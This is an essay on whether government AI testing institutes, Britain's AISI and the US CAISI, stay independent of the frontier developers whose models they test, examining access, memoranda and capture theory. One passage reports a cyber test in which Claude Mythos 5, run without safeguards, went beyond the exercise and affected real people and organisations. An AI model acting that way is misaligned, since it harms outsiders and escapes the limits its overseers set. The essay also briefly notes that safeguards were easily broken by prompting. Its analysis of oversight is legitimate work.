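# Independence of Government AI Institutes from the Developers They Test

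## What the institutes do and what they need from developers

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. Britain founded the first in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies, including France and Japan.

The models that most concern these institutes come from a few frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies decide whether an institute gets access to a model before its public release. They also hold much of the knowledge that good testing requires, and they hire from the same small pool of specialists as the institutes. An institute therefore relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, and this reliance could bias its work in their favor.

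### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened as the AI Safety Institute at the summit Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park, and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the prime minister divided that department's work among other ministries, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office. The institute now describes itself as part of that office. The reorganization also made the Cabinet Office responsible for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector, so the same ministry now promotes AI and tests it.

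The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page describes as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as NIST began to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Most of the publications NIST lists for the center still carry the name CAISI.

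UK AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI tests for a narrower set of risks, namely demonstrable national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but has broader duties. It is "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government", assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Helping American developers is thus part of its assignment, so evidence that it does so is not enough to show that industry has diverted it from another duty.

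Neither institute can stop a release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British body no regulatory powers and no responsibility for release decisions. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still lists the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment among the gaps in British law. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. The White House's broader framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that officials had finalized it in August without publishing it. The US government does have stronger powers, but they are outside CAISI's remit. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any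 foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

UK AISI nonetheless called itself "an independent evaluator" in a statement of its methods (AI Safety Institute, 2024), which also said that it was "not a regulator" but a secondary check. The founding paper had used the word more narrowly, for evaluations independent of commercial pressures. The claim is easy to accept by that standard, since a government laboratory has no model to sell. It is harder to say whether the institute can risk angering a developer, and its own leaders saw that it needed more independence. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, writing as director and chief technology officer, welcomed a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing as a critical step toward "the power and independence required". Britain still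 has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

### From the developer's offer to the published report

An evaluation begins with choosing a model. UK AISI lacks the capacity to test every release, so in 2024 it chose models by how dangerous it estimated they were, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. The developer must then agree to give the testers access, before the model's public release if the evaluation is pre-deployment.

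Developers frequently give testers a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. They make testing harder, because a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may still know how. Attackers can also bypass them. In 2023, UK AISI and the company Faculty AI broke language models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods. Anyone who bypasses the safeguards can use the model without them, so testers need to know what the model can do in that state, as well as how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

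The institutes start with broad automated benchmarks, which put hundreds of questions to the model and give a quick reading of its abilities. Human experts use the results to decide which areas to probe by hand, a practice known as red-teaming. Uplift studies measure the danger more directly. In these studies, which resemble randomized trials, people without special training attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure how much further they get with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. Testers also examine models as agents, systems that plan and act through tools such as a web browser, by giving them a goal and recording what they do.

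In one cyber test, for example, UK AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its general-release models, and told it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In some runs the model went outside the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published an incident report in August 2026. Two further analyses appeared on the same day in October: the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

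The institutes usually give their findings to the developer first. UK AISI does not guarantee that its findings are accurate. In the US, evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes. The developer can then fix the problems the testers found or release the model as it is.

UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. In 2024 UK AISI said that it aimed to publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary and security-sensitive material. The developer decides whether a test happens and what to do about the findings. The institute controls the testing itself and has some say over what the public learns.

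### What a developer can withhold

The institutes' most obvious need from developers is access to their models, which UK AISI lost in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the models at issue as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which had already launched by then. The Trump administration soon changed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), relaying a Telegraph report of 11 October, said that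 American developers could again give the British early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but for Anthropic it had started earlier, with Mythos 5.1.

Although UK AISI had published its incident report on Mythos 5 only in August, the evidence suggests that the episode was not retaliation. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, the White House request covered OpenAI as well, and the official who explained the request to Politico gave as the reason that "they're American companies". The episode therefore does little to show that developers punish institutes for bad news, but it is good evidence that they could, since no British law obliged either company to hand over a model and the launches went ahead.

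A developer can also limit testing without refusing access, by delivering a model only a few days before launch or supplying only the version with safeguards in place. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a hurried test than a model the institute did not test at all. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, an institute can download and run the model without asking. CAISI has assessed several Chinese open-weight models. However, an institute can do this only after release, and it cannot do it for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

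It is harder to tell when a developer is withholding technical knowledge. The founding paper of 2023 observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. A developer can withhold those results, along with details of how it trained the model and how its safeguards work. It can also fail to report accidents, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure. Even the British method of choosing models took into account the computing power used in training, a figure the developer knows best.

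Missing knowledge can distort a test as well as prevent one. The founding paper described an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. A low score may mean that a model lacks a dangerous skill or that the testers did not know how to bring it out, and the developer's staff are usually best placed to tell which. Such errors make a model look safer than it is, even when everyone acts in good faith. UK AISI has reduced its reliance on developers by building its own tests, which took thousands of hours, and its own testing software, Inspect, which other governments and some leading developers now use. However, even good tests do not show how a company trained its model.

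The remaining dependency is staff, though "withholding" fits less well here because developers can hire them away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and note that it pays less than the private sector. The research team had two dozen people in early 2024, so a few job offers from developers could empty a specialty. A tester hoping for such an offer might also soften a finding about a potential employer, and no agreement or budget would show it.

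### What developers get in return

Companies have put up with this for three years partly because it helps them improve security. A developer that learns of a flaw in its safeguards before launch can fix it before an attacker finds it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment testing, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements".

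Governments can also offer knowledge that no private tester has. The founding paper argued that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these tests draw on very sensitive information. A company cannot check its model's answers about weapons against secrets it does not have. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, where testers can use some of that knowledge to evaluate a commercial product.

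Testing can also give developers credibility. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that the leading companies had agreed to a shared objective of supporting public trust in AI safety. Ilott and Leung insisted that the institute's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model's safety. A company can follow that rule exactly and still benefit, because a customer who reads that a government laboratory examined a model before launch may well take that as approval.

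Both sides benefit from the exchange, but UK AISI needs it more than American developers do. Without early access, UK AISI would lose the central part of its current work. An American developer that stopped working with UK AISI would lose a capable tester, but it could still turn to CAISI or to the nonprofit evaluators that Cavanaugh and Camilleri name among UK AISI's growing competitors. CAISI has more leverage than UK AISI because the companies it tests are under the jurisdiction of its own government.

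### Three ways the exchange could go wrong

An institute that depends on a developer has a motive to go easy on it, but people often behave well despite such motives. The exchange alone therefore doesn't establish whether an institute changes what it studies, finds or says. These possible failures also differ enough that evidence about one is little help in judging the others.

To stay on good terms with a developer, an institute might leave a bad finding out of a public report or word it so mildly that readers miss it. This is difficult to detect from outside, because institutes also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and some results would help an attacker.

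The opposite fault is endorsement, where the institute backs a company's claim that a model is safe without having done the work to support it. Evidence of this is easier to find, because an endorsement has to be public to be worth anything, and readers can compare its wording with the tests behind it.

The third possibility is that companies set the research agenda. An institute could publish only candid and accurate reports and still ask only the questions that developers were content to see answered. UK AISI said in 2024 that it had set its initial priorities after consulting industry and academia. Such consultation is sensible in a young field, but it is also how companies would gain this influence. The early agenda did include topics awkward for any company that sells chatbots. In one study, a language model gave career advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. It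 recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

If work of that kind dwindled, companies or ministers might be responsible. The Commerce Department set CAISI's present remit, which stresses cyber, biological and chemical risks. An agenda narrowed by a minister can look the same on paper as one narrowed by industry, and telling them apart takes evidence about who made the decision.

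## What theories of regulatory capture predict for a body without legal powers

Since the 1950s, political scientists and economists have studied capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public interest, and continues to do so over time. Most of the agencies they have studied license firms, set prices or enforce rules. UK AISI and CAISI do none of these things, so the theories need some adjustment before they apply to an AI institute.

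### Regulation as a product

The best-known account of capture is economist George Stigler's 1971 paper "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, much as they might buy any other product, whereas many economists then believed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the state has something to sell because only it has the power to coerce. It can use that power to subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. In return, firms offer campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party members. The public rarely counters their influence, because a bad rule costs each voter too little to be worth studying.

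Stigler's evidence was thin. He found, for example, that American states with short rail routes, where trucks competed most directly with trains, set stricter limits on truck weights. The railroads may have secured these limits to protect themselves from competition, but safety could also explain the pattern, since states with long rail routes may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Later events also fit his theory poorly. By the early 1980s the US had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted many environmental rules that industry opposed.

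An institute without legal powers cannot provide any of the four benefits that Stigler said industries seek from the state, which suggests that developers have little reason to capture one. But it can still make developers appear supervised. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while its supervision was almost entirely nominal. An AI institute could help developers in the same way if legislators treated its voluntary tests as a reason not to pass binding rules. Scholars have often cited Olney's letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it records only what one interested observer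 expected the commission to do.

Stigler described industries that wanted more regulation, as long as it kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. This is closer to what critics fear from AI companies. An institute has no rules to weaken, but a developer could still press for narrower tests or milder reports, or lobby to keep the institute from gaining legal powers.

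### Influence over what officials know and believe

In Stigler's theory, officials knowingly trade favorable regulation for industry's political support. Later writers looked for ways industry could get what it wants from officials who believe they are serving the public.

The term "information capture" first described regulators being overloaded with information. American agencies must consider every comment on a proposed rule, so a well-funded industry can send them more technical material than they can handle. Groups with less money eventually stop taking part. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

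AI institutes more often have too little information than too much, so for them information capture is better understood broadly, as capture through industry's control of what a public body knows and how it frames problems. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, covering both "information management", where a company shares some facts and withholds others, and "agenda-setting", where it influences which problems officials consider and how they measure them. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. An institute with good engineers can argue about those details better than a congressional office can, but it is no better able to check a figure that only the developer has.

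Cultural capture, as proposed in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), makes regulators more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle. Experiments suggest that even arbitrary group membership or status can produce similar effects. Trainee officers in the Swiss military who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. In another study, people whom experimenters labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random.

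Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large financial company. A company executive introduced himself to someone who worked for the company's bank regulator, thinking that person was one of the visitors. The regulator's employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

AI institutes seem exposed to this kind of influence because they recruit the same specialists as developers. But a regulator's identity can also protect it. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often join to protect the environment. People who join an AI institute because they worry about AI may be similarly hard to win over, though if a developer's researchers share that worry, it could also bring the two groups closer.

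Cultural capture is hard to identify because officials always have other reasons for what they believe. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that it is hard to show in data. He had argued earlier that governments should guard against it anyway, because protecting agencies only from bribery leaves them open to every other kind of influence.

### Carpenter and Moss's test

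Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone who alleges it to give an account of the public interest specific enough that critics could show it to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward what the industry wants. There must also be evidence that the industry set out to produce this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

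Carpenter and Moss argue that closeness between an agency and an industry is a good reason to investigate capture but does not prove it. Testers must talk to developers frequently to do their work, so frequent contact is to be expected whether or not an institute is captured. A benefit to the developer does not prove capture either. When an institute finds a flaw before launch, the developer benefits, and so do the people who would have used the flawed model.

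All three conditions are difficult to apply to an AI institute. One could propose that the public interest requires an institute to publish accurate findings promptly unless they would help an attacker. Not everyone would accept that, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. An essay in ProMarket suggests legislative intent as a feasible benchmark, since courts already check whether agencies follow it, but UK AISI has no statute that could provide such a benchmark.

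Showing that industry influence shifted an institute's behavior requires knowing what the institute would have done without it. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, notes that lobbying is observable but influence is not. Historians of an older agency can compare its early years with its later ones, but UK AISI and CAISI have relied on voluntary access from the start, so they have no earlier period of independence. A policy that favors the industry doesn't prove capture either, because, as Coglianese observes, laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce such policies.

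An institute may also fall short because it lacks power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) distinguishes taking part in an evaluation from having the authority and access to run one on one's own terms. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. Its researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili. If such an institute cannot set the terms of its next test, that shows a lack of power but does not show that anyone has diverted it from its purpose.

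Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases. They suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry, comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove. Their standard is therefore sensible for accusing an agency of capture but too strict for deciding whether to take precautions. A government can, for example, bar judges from hearing cases about their own relatives without first proving that any judge has favored one.

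Theories of regulatory capture also distinguish weak from strong capture. Capture is weak when industry influence makes regulation less valuable but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the regulation. An institute that softened its reports but still helped developers fix dangerous flaws would probably be a weak case. It could become a strong one if legislators relied on those reports in concluding that regulation was unnecessary.

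### What experts reported about American AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts about how the AI industry tries to influence American policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the US and Europe, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of possible mechanisms of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

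| Mechanism | What industry does | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials in meetings, hearings and at social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funds or promotes researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Shares information selectively, or withholds it | 9 |
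| Status | Benefits from deference to its expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences the press, which then influences officials | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money to campaigns, or gifts to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays or disrupts official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Sends officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence it had. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern.

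Some of these mechanisms matter much less for an institute than for a legislature, since testers have no election campaigns to fund. Agenda-setting and information management apply more readily, because an institute must decide which risks to test for and needs technical facts from developers. Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, citing NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which had received many industry comments on its framework for managing AI risk. Wei and colleagues also discuss private auditors. One policy analyst thought these auditors were susceptible to indirect influence because they attend the same events as industry representatives.

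The counts show how many interviewees considered a mechanism important, not how much it changed policy. Experts are also more likely to notice lobbying, which leaves public records, than a private conversation about the wording of a test report. The sample was small and not random, and UK AISI was only a few months old during the interviews.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic than most of those interviewees. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes a "growing and outsized influence" over both public narratives and regulation. Even if they are right, influence over legislation does not show that a testing institute has changed a finding.

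### How the fear of losing access could silence an institute

The mechanism most specific to AI institutes is the fear of losing access. Carpenter and Moss mention a similar idea, in which industry threats of political or legal retaliation deter a regulator that would like to serve the public. Wei and colleagues included "private threats" in their list but did not discuss them because they considered them less relevant to the US. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how the problem could arise in AI without any threat. Assessors need good relations with developers to get access to future models, so they may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access.

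In a simple model of this argument, an institute gains B from publishing a criticism, counting both its own reputation and the value of informing the public. Its future access to the developer's models is worth V, and it believes that publishing would end that access with probability q. It therefore publishes only if B is greater than the expected loss, qV. The numbers here and below are illustrations, not estimates. If B is 3 and V is 10, the institute publishes only when q is below 0.3. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the expected loss from 2 to 4 and keep the institute from publishing.

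The developer does not have to do anything for this to happen, because the institute acts on its own estimate of q. If that estimate is too high, the institute might suppress a finding to please a company that would have tolerated it. The public would lose as much as if the company had made a threat, but this would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the industry neither acted nor intended the result.

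In this model, an institute with q = 0.4 still publishes any finding worth more than 4 to it, so it would report a grave danger but suppress a moderate one. A few severe public reports are therefore weak evidence that an institute publishes everything it should. Access to the most capable AI models is presumably worth the most to an institute, so it would tend to be gentlest with the developers that most need scrutiny.

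An institute can also soften a criticism instead of withholding it or publishing it in full. At q = 0.2, publishing in full leaves the institute with a net gain of 1. If milder wording lowers B to 2 and q to 0.05, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the net gain rises to 1.5, so the institute prefers the milder version. The same reasoning applies to the choice of what to test, since an institute can avoid an awkward finding by not looking for it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that evaluation on companies' terms reinforces a narrow purpose centered on the developer.

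A defender of the institute could reply that withholding one disclosure to keep access may serve the public better than publishing it, if that access lets the institute find more serious flaws later. This argument makes the first condition of Carpenter and Moss's test harder to meet. But it could also justify withholding disclosures indefinitely, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last, and access to it more valuable.

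### How accurate reports can mislead

A second hypothetical example shows how selective publication can mislead readers. An institute tests ten models, of which six are sound and four have serious flaws. It publishes reports on half of the sound models (three) and a quarter of the flawed ones (one). Readers see that 25% of the models in the published reports are flawed, compared with 40% of all ten models and 50% of the six unpublished ones.

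Every report in this example is accurate, so checking them one by one would not reveal a problem. Readers are misled because the institute publishes a smaller share of its reports on flawed models than of its reports on sound ones. If it had published half of its reports on flawed models as well, readers would have seen three sound models and two flawed ones, and the 40% share of flawed models would have matched the true rate. An institute can keep many results private without misleading anyone about the overall rate, as long as it doesn't withhold bad results more often than good ones.

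A well-run institute might publish unfavorable results less often than favorable ones without trying to please developers, because a report on a flawed model is more likely to contain details that would help an attacker. A difference in publication rates would therefore be a reason to ask how the institute decides what to publish, but it would not prove capture. Outsiders usually cannot calculate the rates, because they would need to know about the tests that never led to a report.

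### Why developers might tolerate criticism

There are several reasons to think q is low. One is that a developer that cut off an institute just after a critical report would damage its own credibility by appearing to have something to hide. If that prospect reduces q from 0.4 to 0.2, the institute in the first illustration publishes.

However, concern for reputation deters only retaliation that people can see. A developer could deliver its next model a few days before launch and blame the schedule. Suppose a rushed test is a loss of 4 to the institute rather than 10, but the developer is much more willing to impose it, with a probability of 0.8. The expected loss is 3.2, which is more than 3, so the institute stays silent again. Concern for reputation may therefore protect the institute's access to models better than it protects the quality of that access.

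Competition among developers also makes it easier for the institute to criticize them. If the access worth 10 is split equally among five developers, the institute loses only 2 if one withdraws. It would then publish a criticism worth 3 even if it were certain that the developer would withdraw. This protection is weaker when one company's models are well ahead of the rest, or when other developers become more guarded after a rival's bad report. Competition also gives a developer more reason to resist publication, because customers who read about a flaw can switch to a rival.

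A developer that withdrew would also lose the technical benefits of testing, but it gets these from the institute's private report, even if nothing is published. These benefits therefore give the institute more freedom to be frank with the developer than with the public, and one would expect a dependent institute to soften its criticism when it publishes.

Developers get little public credit from a favorable report if readers suspect that the institute would have suppressed an unfavorable one. Developers as a group therefore benefit when an institute is known for criticism, although each would prefer that it criticize the others.

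These replies make capture less likely but don't rule it out. In the model, an institute speaks more freely when it has less to lose, when retaliation is less likely or when publishing brings it more credit. But neither the model nor general theories of capture can be used to work out the value of q for an actual institute and developer. Past events are an imperfect guide. UK AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 was probably not retaliation for its incident report, but another institute that saw only the order of events might still become more cautious.

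### Capture and political control

Elected officials or their staff can also direct what an institute finds or publishes. This political control may harm the public as much as capture does, but the pressure comes from a different source, so different protections would help. For example, a guaranteed right to test models would not help an institute whose minister forbids it to publish the results.

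Carpenter and Moss's definition allows a distinction between capture and political direction. They think deregulation through elected bodies is plausibly less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can approve or reject it at repeated elections. If a new government openly tells an institute to study cyberattacks instead of bias, that is political direction, whether or not the decision is wise. Officials may also do things that developers did not ask for.

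The two pressures can also add up. In the first illustration with q = 0.2, the institute expects to lose 2 in access if it publishes, and it publishes because the criticism is worth 3. If it also expects to anger a minister and lose 1.5 through damage to its budget or its leaders' careers, the total expected loss is 3.5 and it stays silent. An observer who knew only that the institute depended on the developer might blame the developer, although the institute would have published without the minister's pressure.

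Industry can also capture an institute through political control. Stigler paid little attention to the difference between legislators and the agencies below them, and Carpenter and Moss's definition covers the capture of either. A developer that persuaded a minister to stop a report for the company's benefit would be attempting capture through the minister's political control. Establishing the developer's part would require evidence of what it asked for and of whether the minister would have stopped the report anyway.

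## What the written agreements promise and leave out

How vulnerable an institute is to a developer depends partly on what the developer has promised it in writing. Britain has published its three main memoranda with developers, and they contain little about testing. The American agreements seem to promise more, but the US government has published only descriptions of them.

### The Bletchley commitment

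Before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the British government obtained a voluntary commitment from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give UK AISI access to their latest advanced models before release, so that it could evaluate them for various risks. In its critique *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches data and AI, cited reporting that by May 2024 three of the four companies had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their newest models.

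The critique did not name the three companies or explain why they held back. Part of the disagreement may have been over what the commitment covered. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the missing models might include the personal assistants that Google and OpenAI had announced the same week. A developer could call such an assistant a new product built on a model the institute already knew, while a tester could reasonably call it a new model. Google DeepMind also gives a different account of the period. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) said that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, but they did not say how many of those tests came before release.

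Even developers that granted access usually let testers send prompts to the model and read the answers, but not examine its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that this makes it very hard to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to look for. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another. Small changes after a test can alter a model's behavior unpredictably and may override its safety features.

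It also complained more broadly that voluntary testing is like testing a new drug to standards set only by its manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It concluded that testing is meaningful only if someone has the legal power to keep a product off the market. That goes too far, since developers have fixed flaws that UK AISI found even though it had no such power. But the complaint about access has lasted. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that UK AISI had world-class technical capacity but still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

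### What the British memoranda say about testing

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed UK AISI, later signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with each of three developers. An MoU is a written statement of what the parties intend to do together, and usually neither can enforce it in court. The UK government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 14 February 2025, the day the institute took its present name. It published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December.

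Despite the complaints of 2024, the Anthropic memorandum has no term on when the institute would receive new models. Anthropic and the department simply agree to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI, through the company's existing partnership with UK AISI. The OpenAI memorandum is even vaguer. Cooperation "may include" a new program for sharing technical information, and the two sides may explore joint safety research.

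Only Google DeepMind promised access. It agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more information about what those models can do and how they affect the economy and security. The memorandum runs for 36 months and does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, before other outside testers, or just ahead of other users. The same deal gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's research tools. *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the UK government's accompanying press release, describes those tools as existing ones, so "priority" need not mean access before release.

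On the same day, UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate research MoU. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and work by teams from both organizations. Isaac and Larter's account adds access to the company's proprietary models. It also lists research on the social and emotional effects of AI on its users, which the institute's announcement leaves out. These differences may be only editorial, but readers cannot check because neither organization published the MoU.

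In the table below, "none" means that a published memorandum has no such term, and "undisclosed" means that the term may exist in an unpublished text.

| Term | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Google DeepMind research MoU, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Published | Published | Published | **Never published** |
| Early access for UK AISI | None | None | "Priority technical access", with no timing | Access to proprietary models; timing undisclosed |
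| Reduced safeguards | None | None | None | Undisclosed |
| Information exchange | Continued research collaboration | Possible new sharing program | Enhanced exchange on capabilities and their effects | Shared data and ideas |
| Joint publication | None | None | Joint research, with no mention of publication | Joint reports and publications |
| Confidentiality | None | None | Data-privacy rules only | Undisclosed |
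| Institute's right to publish | None | None | None | Undisclosed |
| Length and exit | None | None | 36 months; no exit procedure | Undisclosed |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Undisclosed |

UK AISI can get access in practice that these documents do not mention. It tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, although the Anthropic memorandum has no term about safeguards. Other contracts may cover some of what the memoranda omit. All three published memoranda are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, a standard legal phrase that allows separate contracts on matters such as secrecy and security. A company would normally want such a contract before handing over an unreleased model. If UK AISI has signed any, they would most likely contain whatever right a developer has to review or delay a report, but the government does not appear to have published them.

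The memoranda are therefore a poor guide to how developers treat the institute in practice. In 2024 UK AISI reportedly did not get access that companies had promised, and by 2026 it was getting more than these memoranda required. The memoranda are better evidence of what a developer can do without breaking a written commitment. Anthropic did not breach its published memorandum when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Google DeepMind would find it harder to defend a similar decision, but the institute could not take it to court.

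An agreement between the US and British governments also did not stop the White House from interrupting UK AISI's access that month. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, part of a deal on technology and trade, included a plan for CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen their partnership and exchange staff.

### Growth, public services and testing in one deal

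Testing takes up a small part of the British memoranda. The first section of the Google DeepMind document covers AI in public services, including a possible "Gemini for Government" and a version of the company's Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. The second covers scientific research, and UK AISI appears in the third. OpenAI and the department agreed to seek uses for advanced models throughout government, in areas that might include justice, defense and education, and to explore how OpenAI could help build British computing infrastructure. Anthropic's memorandum covers online public services, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for startups.

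The government presented the Google DeepMind deal similarly. Its press release led with growth and public services, announced that the company would open an automated research laboratory in Britain, and mentioned Google's earlier £5 billion investment in the country. The secretary of state, whose department wanted all these things, signed the memorandum with the head of the company. UK AISI is not a party to it.

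Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that OpenAI could gain from such deals because regulators who depend on its tools might favor it in policy decisions. Critics called an earlier British deal with Google "dangerously naive" because it could make the public sector too reliant on technology firms and make those firms harder to regulate (DESIblitz, 2025).

These critics had regulators and politicians in mind, but their argument also applies to a testing institute. A quarrel with Google DeepMind could cost the institute access to models, and it could also harm its department's work with the company on schools, laboratories and government software. A minister might therefore prefer a less critical report even if the testers were willing to risk their access. The memoranda show that ministers had a reason to interfere, though they are not evidence that any minister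 has done so.

The government answers that the memoranda are voluntary, do not bind anyone and do not prejudge what it will buy. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, which is the most detailed on this point, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process. The memorandum creates no financial commitments, and neither side intends to do anything that could cause an organizational conflict of interest in future procurement.

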